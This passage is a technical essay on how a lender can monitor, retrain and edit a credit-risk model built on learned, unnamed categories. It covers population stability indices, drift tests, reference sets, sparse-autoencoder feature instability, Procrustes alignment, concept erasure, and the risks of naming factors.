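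To tell these changes apart, the lender can divide z1 into bands and track each band's share of applicants and default rate. It can also keep some old applications and rescore them periodically.

| What changed | Share of applicants in each band | Default rate in each band | z1 of the stored applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicants | Shifts | Stays as predicted | Stays the same |
| The link to default | Stays the same | Departs from the prediction | Stays the same |
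| The encoder | Usually shifts | Usually departs from the prediction | Changes |

### The population stability index

To track the shares, most banks use the population stability index, or PSI. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give its formula. For each band, one takes the new share minus the old share and multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one. The index is the sum over all bands:

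PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new / old)

Suppose that when the lender built its model, 50% of applicants had a low z1, 30% a middling one and 20% a high one, and that the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The low band adds −0.1 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, to the PSI, the middle band adds nothing, and the high band adds 0.1 × ln(1.5), or 0.041, for a total of about 0.063. Under the customary rule, which du Pisanie and colleagues trace to Lewis, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. This shift therefore counts as no substantial change. But if borrowers in the three bands default at rates of 4%, 10% and 20%, the lender should now expect 10.6% of its borrowers to default instead of 9%, or 160 more defaults per 10,000 loans.

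If the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20% but the default rate in the high band doubles from 20% to 40%, the overall default rate rises from 9% to 13%. The PSI is still exactly zero, because each band's new share equals its old one, which makes every term 0 × ln(1). The formula uses only the shares, so it cannot detect a change in outcomes alone. The PSI can also miss a change of encoder. If the values of z1 are distributed symmetrically around zero, a new encoder that reverses their sign leaves every share unchanged.

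Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, looked for changes in the link between scores and early repayment, using American mortgages from the Freddie Mac dataset. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance, so early repayments can jump even though the scores still identify the likeliest borrowers as well as before. Xu's method takes each month's number of early repayments as given and examines only which loans were repaid. This removes the overall level of repayment from the calculation and leaves the strength of the link.

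On data from 2016 to 2025, a separate alarm for the overall level first went off in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one unchanged since 2015. An alarm for changes in the link showed a weakening in the unchanged model in April 2018 and a strengthening in the retrained one in August 2019. However, neither model's link fell demonstrably below the limit Xu had set in advance. The PSI does not depend on which loans the borrowers repaid.

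Xu's results are also a reason not to read too much into the AUC. When Xu simulated outcomes with the link held fixed, the variance of the retrained model's monthly AUC was still 78% of its actual variance in the years used to develop the method, and 70% in the later years. A team that investigated every dip would spend much of its time on noise and changes in the mix of loans.

The usual PSI alarm levels are not adjusted for sample size, so small batches can cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches from an unchanging set of census records for 30 simulated days, using ten bands and an alarm level of 0.2. The PSI raised a false alarm every day with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Sampling noise alone produces an average PSI of roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the batch size. For ten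 bands and 50 records that is 0.18, close to the alarm level.

Ordinary significance tests have the opposite fault and can flag changes so small that hardly any lender would care about them. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the split between men and women among 100,000 customers goes from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5, and the test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%.

### Testing a whole embedding at once

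Checking categories one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose a high z1 and a low z2 each count against an applicant. If the two used to be unrelated but now tend to occur together, more applicants will have both, even if the share with each one hasn't changed. Several tests therefore compare whole embeddings.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a two-sample test, used to check whether two sets of cases could have come from the same population. It relies on a measure of similarity between any two embeddings, which is close to 1 if they nearly coincide and close to 0 if they are far apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity among the old cases, plus the average among the new ones, minus twice the average between old and new. It is near zero if the two populations are the same. Shuffling the old and new cases together many times and recalculating the squared MMD each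 time shows how large a value chance could produce.

Another approach is to train a classifier on half of the cases to tell old ones from new ones, then test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it will be correct about half the time. It also produces a useful ranking of the cases that look most unlike the old ones.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses each case and then tries to restore it. It learns to do this well for the kinds of case in its training data. The average difference between the original and restored cases is called the reconstruction error, and if it rises, the new cases probably include unfamiliar kinds. The error needn't rise if the lender is only getting more of a familiar kind, so this method is better at detecting new kinds of case than changes in the mix.

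An early comparison of such tests came from Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. They took two standard collections of small images and altered the test images by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class, among other things. They varied how severe the change was and how many images it affected, and recorded how often each method noticed. With 100 new images, the best version of MMD noticed 43% of the shifts and the old-versus-new classifier 21%. With 1,000, the figures were 61% and 51%. (They used autoencoders only to compress the images before testing, so their results say little about reconstruction error as an alarm.)

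Rabanser and colleagues got the best results with a simpler method. They took the class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier, tested each one separately and corrected for the number of tests. This detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images and 70% with 1,000. They were surprised that separate tests did about as well as joint ones. They also noted that compression can hide a shift completely, since many different inputs can produce the same compressed values. The lender's encoder reduces each application to two numbers, so the lender's applicants could change considerably without changing either number.

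More recent work suggests that the best test depends on how many columns a change affects. Singh shifted a single column, age, by up to 20 years. A test on individual columns detected the largest shift on up to 90% of the affected days, compared with 46% for the old-versus-new classifier and almost none for MMD with default settings.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares alarms based on raw embeddings, on the unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder, and on yes/no questions that a language model proposed as the data came in. In one stream of restaurant reviews, the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The language model soon proposed a question about ambiance, and the alarm based on its questions was the fastest. Another stream held notes drafted by an AI scribe in a hospital's rheumatology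 department, before and after an update that changed their overall structure and length. The embedding alarm was faster there than the other two. Averaging the embedding and question alarms did well on every stream, so a team that doesn't know what kind of change to expect has good reason to run both.

### Scoring the same cases again

New applicants' embeddings can change because the applicants changed or because the encoder did, and even a reliable test on those embeddings can't show which. To find out, the lender needs a reference set, a fixed collection of cases that every version of the model scores. It might store 500 complete applications with their original z1 and z2 values, and run the applications through the encoder every week. The applications never change, so any difference beyond rounding must come from the encoder. The lender should compare the values case by case, because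 an average of zero would stay at zero if the sign of every z1 value were reversed. A reference set also works when a supplier runs the encoder and the lender has no file to fingerprint.

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) froze a video encoder and sorted its outputs into eight numbered symbols with no assigned meaning. Clips of contrasting actions produced the symbols in different proportions. Since the encoder was fixed, the differences had to come from the clips.

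Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a reference set on a closely related problem. Companies often use one language model to grade another system's answers, and when the grades fall, either the system has got worse or the grader has become stricter. Li set aside some items with human grades and had the current grader re-score them at regular intervals. The method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs where an update silently replaced it with another version, and in 110 of 120 where it was given stricter instructions. The grader has to re-score the reference items often enough for evidence of its change to build up before, or soon after, the main alarm; otherwise the method attributes the change to the system. An encoder should be easier to check than a grader, because the lender can compare the encoder's current outputs with its earlier ones and needs no human grades.

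An encoder change can be hard to spot without a check of this kind. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from their embeddings, then kept it fixed while adding noise to the embeddings to imitate an encoder update. The AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes. Monitoring confidence would have given little warning. Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance as tiny, but by their own formula it comes to about 0.6 of an embedding's length, and a real update isn't random noise. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how confident a failing model can remain than of how often updates make models fail. Still, a switch between very different encoders can be just as drastic.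 *Drift-Adapter* (2025) reports a simulated switch in which searches that mixed old and new text embeddings achieved only 21% of the recall of a full rebuild.

A reference set can't reveal changes in the data feeds. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new credit provider enters the market and checks everybody's credit for marketing. Every potential customer now has an extra enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's actual risk has changed. The stored applications still contain the old counts, so their scores stay the same, and the lender might conclude that riskier people are applying. The PSI can't distinguish extra enquiries like these from a real rise in risk either. When a supplier changes a feed, the surest check is to run the old and new feeds side by side for the same people on the same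 day.

### Waiting for outcomes

Only outcomes can reveal a change in the link, so detecting one is as slow as back-testing. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that default usually means three missed payments in a twelve-month cycle, so a lender can compare predictions with results only after a year. Very little of that delay comes from needing a large sample. If 200 borrowers a month fall in the high band and their default rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the lender will see about 80 defaults where it expected 40, with a standard deviation of about 6. One month's borrowers would be enough to detect the change, but their results arrive a year after the loans went out, and by then the lender has made eleven or twelve more months of loans at the wrong price.

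In the meantime, the lender can use the shares and the reference set. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that methods that compare distributions need no outcomes, but the shifts they find may not harm performance. The system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) compares recent embeddings with a reference window and estimates which type of drift is under way, with little or no immediate supervision. Its estimates of changes in the link must rely on an assumption about how those changes relate to changes in the inputs, because the embeddings contain no evidence that defaults have doubled if the applicants look the same.

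### Five hundred tests at once

The lender has two categories to watch, but a sparse autoencoder or a text encoder could easily give it 500. If the lender tests each one monthly at the 5% level, it should expect 500 × 0.05 = 25 alarms a month when nothing has changed, or 300 a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of a month without any alarm is 0.95^500, about 7 in a trillion. Overlap between categories makes the alarms cluster without reducing their expected number, and a cluster is easy to mistake for a real event.

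The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each category then gets an alarm level of 0.01%, and the chance of any false alarm in a month is at most 5%. The price is lower sensitivity. A shift has to reach about 3.9 standard errors instead of 2 to set off an alarm, so the lender needs nearly three times as many cases to have the same 80% chance of catching a given shift. (Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without it.)

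Checking repeatedly leads to false alarms, just as checking many categories does. Li found that the common practice of re-running a test at the 5% level after each new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In another set of runs, 16 of 60 apparent detections came before the change had happened.

Li and Xu both use tests designed for constant checking, which work like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets part of it on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. Because of those odds, an alarm set to go off at 20 units has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ever going off when nothing has changed, however often anyone checks.

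A stricter alarm goes off less often by mistake but takes longer to detect a real change. *KAISEN* (2026) reports tests on clinical risk models in which doubling the alarm threshold cut false alarms more than fivefold. But the monitor then caught 38 of 48 deliberate shifts instead of 41, and the average number of patients scored by a degraded model before the alarm rose from about 1,800 to 3,400. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a late one, which staff will find hard to judge for a category they can't describe.

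### After the alarm

An alarm on z2 doesn't indicate a cause or a remedy, so somebody has to start an investigation. If one of the lender's categories had the well-tested name "recent job loss" and it rose in March, a manager would ask which employers had cut staff and might tighten lending in one town or offer borrowers there a payment holiday.

The hospital staff who worked with Zhou's team found the alarm based on questions easier to act on than the faster one based on embeddings, because it showed them what had changed. For example, after the update, doctors less often had to restructure the scribe's notes or cut redundant material from them.

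For z2, the investigators would first rescore the reference set. If its values haven't changed, the encoder is the same, and they can retrieve the cases responsible for the shift. These might be the applicants who now fall in the lowest band of z2, or the ones that an old-versus-new classifier most confidently labels as new. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) offers a method for finding such cases with formal guarantees, tested on image embeddings.

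Next, the investigators compare the named inputs of those cases with the inputs of earlier applicants in the same band. Suppose incomes, debts and late payments are much the same, but the length of the current job is blank for 60% of the new group, against 5% of the old one. The investigators then trace the data back to its source to find out when the blanks began and what else happened that day. They may find that a data supplier changed its file format on 3 March and that the encoder reads a blank as zero months. They would then repair the feed and reconsider anyone refused since that date. If the entries had instead been complete and shown many short jobs around one town, a factory closure would have been the likelier cause, and the feed would not have needed repair.

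Rabanser and colleagues carried out a small investigation of this kind after their tests unexpectedly raised an alarm on the original split of a well-known set of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed to be random. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. The researchers then compared the classifier's answers on the most unusual images with the true labels and concluded that the shift was harmless. A lender can copy most of this procedure, but it would have to wait for the true labels.

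The search would have been shorter if the category had a name, but still necessary. The blank job lengths could also have set off an alarm on a category named "recent job loss", and a manager who trusted that name might have cut lending in a town where nobody had lost a job. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that a question proposed by a language model may detect something that only accompanies the real cause.

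The search can also fail. If z2 combines thirty inputs and each has moved a little, the comparison will show thirty small differences and no obvious cause. The lender must then either tighten its limits on a suspicion or keep lending as before until the first outcomes come in.

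## How can a model be changed when no one knows what its parts stand for?

Lenders often retrain a model because new loans have matured, a supplier has withdrawn a field, or a check has found a fault. If the inputs have names, retraining mostly changes the weights. "Late payments" is still a count of late payments, whatever its new weight. But retraining an encoder can change the categories themselves, even when every prediction stays the same.

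### The same predictions from different categories

Suppose the lender retrains its encoder and gets two new categories, which happen to be related to the old ones like this:

z1′ = −z2 and z2′ = z1

When the lender refits the formula, the weights move to match:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.6·z1′ + 0.8·z2′

The applicant who had z1 = 1.5 and z2 = −0.5 now has z1′ = 0.5 and z2′ = 1.5. The log-odds are −2 + 0.3 + 1.2 = −0.5, so the predicted risk is still 38%. Every other applicant also keeps the same score, because the new formula is the old one with its terms relabelled. Back-testing and calibration checks would give the same results for both versions.

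But suppose someone on the lender's operations team once wrote the rule "review if z1 is above 1". The applicant used to trigger it and no longer does, because z1 is now 0.5. Another applicant, whose old values were z1 = 0 and z2 = −1.5, now has a z1 of 1.5 and goes to review, although their risk is 25% under both versions.

On a chart with z1 and z2 as its axes, the new encoder has rotated all the applicants by a quarter circle, and the formula's weights have rotated by the same angle. Rotating both by any other angle would also leave the weighted sum unchanged. Matrix factorisation allows rotation too, because rotating the customers' and the products' lists of numbers together doesn't affect its predictions. Without further constraints, one could even stretch or mix the customers' numbers and adjust the products' numbers to compensate. The usual penalty on large values rules out most of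 these changes and leaves only rotations and reflections. Factor analysis, which psychologists use to summarise test scores, also allows rotation, and analysts traditionally choose the angle that makes the factors easiest to name.

Other methods leave less undetermined. Principal component analysis determines everything except each component's sign, but if two components have nearly the same variance, a slightly different sample can rotate the pair. Rerunning a clustering algorithm may renumber the groups, which is easy to correct, but it may also produce different groups if it starts from different points. A sparse autoencoder's categories can't be rotated freely, because a rotation would make too many of them active at once. In principle, only their order is arbitrary. In practice, retraining often produces different categories, and researchers have spent much of the past two years measuring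 how often this happens.

### How far two training runs agree

A network begins training with random weights, which depend on a setting called the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. Each category has one list of numbers in the encoder, which detects it, and another in the decoder, which helps to rebuild the original activity. To compare two runs, Paulo and Belrose paired off their categories so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder lists and once with the decoder lists. They counted a category as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for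 two at right angles.)

Two training runs on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 categories each, shared only 30% of them, compared with 42% on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the categories in any one run appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared categories were sensible. One run had a category for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the category paired with it in another run responded to fragments inside longer words. After retraining, anyone who had built a rule on the first category would have had no matching category to apply it to.

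The 30% figure depends on the type of autoencoder and its training. Paulo and Belrose found better agreement with an older type that penalizes activity than with the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest categories active. Agreement also improved with longer training and declined with larger sets of categories. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with well-chosen settings. Their measure is an average over matched pairs, so it isn't directly comparable to a count of pairs above a threshold. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average similarity of only about 0.35 across seeds, for networks that solve physics equations.

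Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) may partly explain this spread in *Beyond SAEs*. They made artificial data from categories they had chosen, then tested whether autoencoders could recover those categories. Existing methods did well when there were relatively few categories and all were about equally common, but much worse when there were many and most were rare. Nobody knows which case real models resemble more.

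Ordinary performance tests reveal little of this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference at preserving the model's predictions, but only 2% of its categories strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

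Categories that rarely reappear when training is repeated can still matter. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. In their main set-up, 52% of the categories reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The unstable categories mattered less on average, and switching off four times as many of them damaged the model's predictions less than switching off the stable ones. This is reassuring about a model's overall accuracy, but less so for an organisation that answers to individuals, because a rarely active category may still decide a few people's cases.

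Although few of the unstable categories reappeared individually, together they occupied much the same region in every run, as if each run had drawn different axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true categories lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. At least some of the instability therefore seems to be the lender's rotation on a smaller scale, though the researchers don't claim that this accounts for every unstable category.

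### What repeatable training costs

A simple remedy is to penalise large weights during training. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did this for Pythia-70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* and compared three seeds. The share of working categories that appeared in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the categories stopped working, which left 1,699 out of 16,384 in one of their models. The number of shared categories therefore rose from at most 330 or so to roughly 600, a real gain but far smaller than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller autoencoder without the penalty would have learned similar categories.

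Choi and colleagues avoid this loss by replacing the encoder, which normally estimates in a single pass which categories are active and how strongly. Their method instead solves a small optimisation problem for each input, and discourages categories that are active together from becoming too similar. Across four small vision and language models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84 for the categories' directions and 0.78 for their activity on the same inputs. These results were 1.9% and 13.3% higher than those of the strongest existing method on each measure. The method needs more computation, and nobody has shown that it works for models with billions of parameters.

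An organisation could also train several autoencoders and keep the categories that recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this and briefly retrained the result, it reconstructed the original activity almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. They needed only a modest number of runs.

Keeping the same list of categories may not be enough, though. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some lists, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still disagree about which categories are active in a given case. If a lender keeps its categories but retrains the encoder that detects them, the new encoder could assign different categories to the same applicant.

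### Keeping dependent systems working

The review rule broke because somebody had used z1 for a purpose the model's owners didn't know about. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google call such users "undeclared consumers". They recommend restricting access to a model's outputs so that teams have to register before using them. For signals that may change, they suggest keeping a frozen version. For example, a team can keep its current mapping of words to topic clusters until someone has thoroughly checked an update. Frozen versions go stale, and maintaining several at once costs money.

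*Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (Singh, Vu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that gives each YouTube video a series of learned code numbers. A network first condenses the video's content into an embedding. The system picks the nearest entry from a list of learned patterns, subtracts it from the embedding, picks the entry nearest to the remainder from a second list, and so on. The positions of the chosen entries in their lists form the video's code. Videos with similar content tend to share the first few numbers, although nobody named those numbers. The researchers then froze this encoder and used the codes to train the model that ranks videos.

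To test whether the codes would last, the researchers built two versions from data about six months apart. A ranking model trained on recent viewing data performed about equally well with either version, so half a year of new videos hadn't made the older codes noticeably worse. But the ranking model had learned each set of codes from scratch, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on the old codes could use the new ones. There's no reason to expect that it could, since entry 27 in one list needn't resemble entry 27 in the other.

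If the lender has to replace its encoder, it can try to turn the new categories back into the old ones. For this it needs some applications that both encoders have processed, such as its reference set. Let A be a table of the old values, with one row for each application, and B the same table with the new values. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection R that brings B as close as possible to A:

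minimise ‖BR − A‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries, and the condition ensures that R rotates or reflects the points without stretching them. To find R, one calculates BᵀA and uses a standard routine, singular value decomposition, to write it as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ is a stretch. Leaving out the stretch gives R = UVᵀ.

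For the lender's two encoders, R converts (z1′, z2′) into (z2′, −z1′). The applicant at (0.5, 1.5) goes back to (1.5, −0.5), and the review rule applies again. Real encoders rarely differ by a pure rotation, so the lender should calculate R from half of the stored applications and check it on the rest. Such a mapping can still be good enough for many uses. *Drift-Adapter*, which measured how badly searches fail when they mix old and new embeddings, reports that simple learned mappings, including Procrustes, recovered 95–99% of the recall of a full rebuild in its main tests. But no rotation can restore a category that the new encoder never learned.

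Alternatively, the lender can make compatibility part of training. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, worked on face recognition, where replacing an encoder normally means processing every stored photograph again. They required the new encoder's output to work with the old classifier as well as the new one. In the lender's case, training would minimise this sum:

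error of the new formula + λ × error of the old formula on the new categories

The number λ determines how much compatibility counts. A higher value protects the old formula better but may make the new model less accurate.

This protects only the old formula. An encoder could move the applicant from (1.5, −0.5) to (0.9, −1.3) without changing the formula's result, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.3 is still 1.5. But z1 would now be below 1, and the review rule would fail. To protect the rule as well, the lender would have to add the old values of z1 to the training target, which it can do only if it knows the rule exists.

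Whatever the lender chooses, it can run both versions on the same applicants for a few weeks and act only on the old one's scores. It should compare individual decisions, not just totals. Suppose each version refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, but they agree on only 2,700 of those refusals. The refusal rate is the same, but the new version would refuse 300 people the old one approved and approve 300 the old one refused. Loan officers can read a sample of those 600 files before the switch. The comparison will also expose a broken rule if the trial includes the systems that depend on the model.

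### Removing something on purpose

In all these cases, the lender wants as little as possible to change. At other times, it wants to remove one particular influence, which is straightforward if that influence has a named term. Hospital staff who object to the asthma term in an additive model can set it to zero, and the scores of patients without asthma will not change. If the lender's formula had a term of 0.3 for each unpaid medical bill, deleting it would lower the log-odds of an applicant with two such bills by 0.6, which would reduce a risk of 38% to 25%. The lender knows exactly how such an edit changes each score, though it may still regret making it.

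Suppose the lender has promised to stop using information about whether an application came through a broker. No term in the model is named for brokers, but applicants who came through one average 0.4 higher on z1 and 0.3 higher on z2 than the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that z1 and z2 are uncorrelated and that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all applicants.

The obvious edit is to ablate z1, which means switching it off. This removes 64% of the variation in the log-odds, since z1 contributes 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance and z2 contributes 0.6² = 0.36. The lender therefore loses most of its information about credit risk. Some information about brokers remains, because z2 also carries it. Before the edit, broker applicants scored 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.14 higher on average in log-odds. Afterwards they score 0.18 lower, so the edit reverses the difference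 and makes it larger.

Concept erasure is more precise. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that requires examples labeled for the trait, in this case past applications that the lender knows did or did not come from a broker. The method finds the combination of categories that separates the two groups and removes only that combination. Afterwards, no linear model can use the categories to guess the trait any better than it could without them. LEACE makes the smallest average change, measured by squared distance, of all the corrections that achieve this.

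With the simple assumptions above, the direction to remove is the difference between the two groups' averages, scaled to length 1, which is u = (0.8, 0.6). Each applicant's values z then become

z − (z·u)u

(In general, one first rescales the categories so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then undoes the rescaling afterwards.) For the applicant at (1.5, −0.5), z·u is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so the corrected values are (0.78, −1.04). The edit reduces the average difference between broker applicants and the others to zero and removes only about 8% of the variation in the log-odds.

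Erasure is very useful for models like this one because the lender needs a name only for the trait, not for z1 or z2. A side effect is that the method corrects every applicant according to their position along u, so this applicant's predicted risk falls from 38% to 32% whether or not a broker sent them. If broker applicants do default more often, the model will now understate their risk. The guarantee also covers only linear models. If broker applicants were unusually common at both extremes of z1, for instance, their average might match everyone else's, and a more flexible model could still identify many of them.

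Erasure also has to be repeated after retraining. If the lender erased the old direction u from the rotated categories, where the applicant is at (0.5, 1.5), the predicted risk would drop to 15%, but the average difference between the groups would not change because it is now at right angles to u.

A sparse autoencoder gives an editor thousands of categories to choose from, but the evidence so far is discouraging about finding one that makes exactly the intended change. Jedryszek and Crook added individual categories to a language model's activity while it wrote text, and asked another model to judge whether the text had moved towards what the category's description predicted. This worked in 6.3% of trials without the weight penalty and 13.0% with it, but the second figure excludes 115 of 300 categories for which they couldn't get a valid description. Ghosh and colleagues tested autoencoders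 on removing knowledge of a chosen subject while preserving the rest. The results depended more on how the autoencoder had been set up than those of any other test they used.

A category can also have gaps, which researchers call absorption when a more specific category responds in its place. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, give the example of a category for words starting with S that fails to respond to "short" because a more specific category responds instead. An editor who switched off the general category would leave such exceptions in place. Jin and colleagues reduced absorption with a training penalty that discourages overlapping categories from sharing the same function. They didn't test whether the penalty makes different training runs agree on their categories.

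### Why a single change spreads

Sculley and colleagues sum up the difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They argue that if the distribution of one input changes, the weights and importance of all the others may change too, and that adding or removing an input has the same effect. They mean inputs with names, like vaccination in Lipton's flu example, but the same thing happens with learned categories.

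Suppose now that z1 and z2 have a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0, and that the lender drops z2 and refits the model. In ordinary linear regression, the weight on z1 would rise from 0.8 to 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−0.6) = 1.1, and the result in logistic regression would be roughly similar. Each unit of z1 would then multiply the odds of default by about 3.0 instead of 2.2, though nobody had meant to change z1's effect.

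A change to one input spreads further in a model with learned categories, because each category usually mixes many inputs. If the lender's application form starts asking for household income instead of personal income, z1 and z2 may both change for every applicant who lives with a partner. The formula, the review rule and any correction for brokers all use those values, so they are all affected. When the lender retrains the model to fix this, the encoder may combine the inputs differently, so the lender needs to check each of these parts again.

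Changing the text that a model reads can have similar effects. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked at which categories of a sparse autoencoder were active on a noun, such as "shovel", and then put adjectives in front of it. Typically 20% to 60% of the original categories switched off, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and the share grew as the researchers added adjectives. Some loss is unavoidable in TopK autoencoders, because the number of active categories is fixed and a new one has to displace another. But the researchers also found losses in types without a fixed number. In many cases, the category had been active at an earlier stage of the model's processing, so the information wasn't necessarily lost. A rule that depended on that category being active at a particular point would still have failed because of an irrelevant adjective.

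Sculley and colleagues suggest containing such effects by training separate models for separate parts of a problem and combining their outputs. The lender could have one model for income and another for repayment history, and retrain either without changing the other's categories. But they warn that improving one model can make the combination worse. Combined models often work well because their errors differ and partly cancel out, and the improved model's remaining errors may be more like the other's.

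## Can categories be named after training, and can the names be trusted?

The rule "review if z1 is above 1" broke when the lender retrained its encoder. If the rule's author had been able to write "review if the applicant has recently borrowed to repay other debts", a colleague could have checked the rule against the files after every update. An analyst could propose such a name in an afternoon by reading the fifty applications with the highest z1 and writing down what they share, but checking whether the name is right takes much longer.

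### Naming factors and clusters

Analysts named learned categories in this way long before neural networks became common. Psychologists often run a factor analysis on a questionnaire, which replaces many answers with a few factors, each standing for a group of answers that tend to rise and fall together. Each question has a loading on each factor, a number that measures how closely the two are related, and the analyst names the factor with a word that covers the questions with large loadings. Marketing departments name clusters of customers in much the same way. They might call cluster 4 "young professionals" because many of its members are under 35 and live in cities.

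Textbooks warn against the naming fallacy, the assumption that a factor is understood or correctly labelled just because it has a name. Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, showed how easy this mistake is to make. They took random numbers from a printed table and, before analysing them, labelled them as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits. A standard procedure produced nine factors that summarised 71% of the variation, and all nine were easy to name. For example, they named a factor with large loadings for "warm", "active", "enthusiastic" and "ambitious" "social leadership". They could even recall published studies that supported their results.

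The patterns came from chance. Twenty traits make 190 pairs, and with only 50 raters, about one in twenty unrelated pairs will have a correlation of at least 0.28, positive or negative, which leaves an analyst with nine or ten apparent connections to explain. Armstrong and Soelberg then looked at 46 published studies from six journals and found that 30 reported no measure of their factors' reliability. They recommended comparing the factors from two halves of the data, writing down the expected factors before looking, and running the same analysis on random numbers.

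Once a factor has a name, people may also start to treat it as a cause. In the abstract of a seminar called *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele says that researchers often interpret a factor as a single real quantity with its own effects, though their statistics have not established this. If the lender called z1 "recklessness", its staff might say that recklessness causes default and look for ways to discourage it, even though the formula shows only that applicants with a high z1 default more often.

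### Checking that there is something to name

Before testing a name, an analyst can test whether people see any pattern in the category. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced such a test for topic models. A topic model learns a set of topics from a collection of documents and treats each document as a mixture of them. Each topic assigns a probability to every word. Researchers usually printed a topic's most probable words and assumed they meant something.

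In the word-intrusion test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. Almost everyone picks "apple" from a list that otherwise contains dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. When the five words have nothing in common, people guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

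Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight online workers did each set of tasks. One topic consisted of the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, though it belonged to the topic.

Surprisingly, better-fitting models could be harder for people to interpret. One of the three, the correlated topic model, takes account of which topics tend to occur together. It was generally the best at predicting the words of unseen documents, but people found the intruder least often in its topics. Chang and colleagues suggested that this might be partly a fault of the test, because an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot. They also thought that more fine-grained topics were less useful to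 people. In any case, the lender can't conclude from a good AUC that z1 has a meaning somebody could find.

A model can also assign a topic to the wrong documents even when the topic's words belong together. Chang and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which people saw an article's title and opening alongside four topics and picked the topic that didn't belong. The lender could similarly check z1 on individual applicants' files, not just on the few that suggested the name.

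### How automated interpretation works

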